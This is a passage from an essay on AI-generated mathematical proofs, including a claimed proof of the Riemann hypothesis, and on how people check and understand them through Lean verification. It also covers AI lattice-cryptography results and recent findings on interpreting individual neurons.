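The last two steps use methods that number theorists know well, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November it had reduced the first step to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, but it had not proved any of them outright. Two days later, three mathematicians proposed a public collaboration to produce a proof that people can read. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared at the very end of the month, so the proof may soon have a written version. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for Thorne's talk on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

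Part of the obstacle is breadth. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. No one person knows all of that well, but specialists can each take a part, as they did with the classification of the finite simple groups.

The two proofs also bear on the abstraction barrier. OpenAI's needed no new concepts. Zador, a neuroscientist who mapped the fields each step of Alpöge's proof belongs to, writes that as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics either. Both results are what we would expect if AI trained on human work can only recombine human ideas. But recombination was enough to settle a problem that people had failed to solve for more than 160 years, with a proof they could not immediately follow. So even if the barrier exists, it may not keep AI near the human level.

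So far, the Riemann proof looks more like the work of Vinge's faster mind than of his different one, because people can follow the parts they have worked through and are short of time. That shortage could get worse. If a team of experts needed two weeks for each of the 377 results OpenAI announced in one day, it would need more than 14 years to get through them all. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao argues that mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for "proof digestion", the work of explaining results and finding better proofs.

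### Checking without understanding

Fukui uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why. He thinks people have to close this gap because "methods only travel through minds". That claim may be too strong now that AI systems can also read a proof and adapt it. But if only AI systems learn and build on the methods, people will fall further behind with each new result.

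The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They hold that a proof must be something people can share and understand, so the Lean code doesn't count as one. That is a reasonable view of what mathematicians want from a proof, but it doesn't affect whether the hypothesis is true, which is what matters to someone who only needs to use it.

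Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, has first-hand experience of checking work without expertise. In 2026 he submitted a proof that no three-by-three magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted it but found no mistake, and suggested that he write it in Lean. He did so, with AI agents doing most of the typing, and discovered that one step depended on a claim he had never proved.

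People still have to understand the question for a check of this kind to be useful. Lean assigns a value to the zeta function even at the number 1, where mathematicians leave it undefined. If that value had been zero, an early version of the formal Riemann hypothesis would have been false for a trivial reason. Two mathematicians worked out that the value is about −0.98, and the current version excludes the number 1. For most important decisions, such as how to run a health service, nobody can write the question precisely enough for a kernel to check the answer.

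Cryptography falls between the two. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on results an internal Claude model had found about lattices, the mathematical structures behind much of the encryption meant to resist quantum computers. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), from The Record, reports that Lean had checked the proofs. One paper describes a new quantum attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

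Lean can confirm how the work of the attack grows with the size of the problem, but someone has to decide what this means for encryption in use. The attack takes "quasi-polynomial" time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time. For a problem of size 1,024, 2^n is about 10^308 and n^(log₂ n) is about 10^30. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the two main US standards, though the panel expects the attack to improve. The assessment is also dated November, so the panel either worked very fast or saw the papers early. Either way, its members understood the results well enough to advise people to carry on moving to the new encryption.

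### Reading neurons

People might understand everything an AI tells them and still not know how it works inside. Each artificial neuron in a network responds to certain inputs, and the standard view has been that most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated concepts. For example, a neuron might respond to both legal language and pictures of cats, so an observer could learn little from its activity.

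Two recent findings suggest that networks are easier to interpret than this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

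If these findings hold for the largest models, they remove one reason for thinking that such systems must be opaque. But they describe individual parts, and a decision depends on the way many parts work together. If a calculation used 20 neurons chosen at random, the chance that each had a single main job would be about 12%. Even someone who knew every neuron's job might not understand the decision, just as a reader can know every word in the Lean proof without yet seeing why the argument works.

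Large models also have far too many neurons for people to study one by one. Researchers can have an AI label the neurons, but then they must trust the labels or find a way to check them. The labels must use words that people know. If a more capable model had a neuron for a concept that people lack, researchers would have to learn the concept before they could name it, perhaps from examples, as the grandmasters did.
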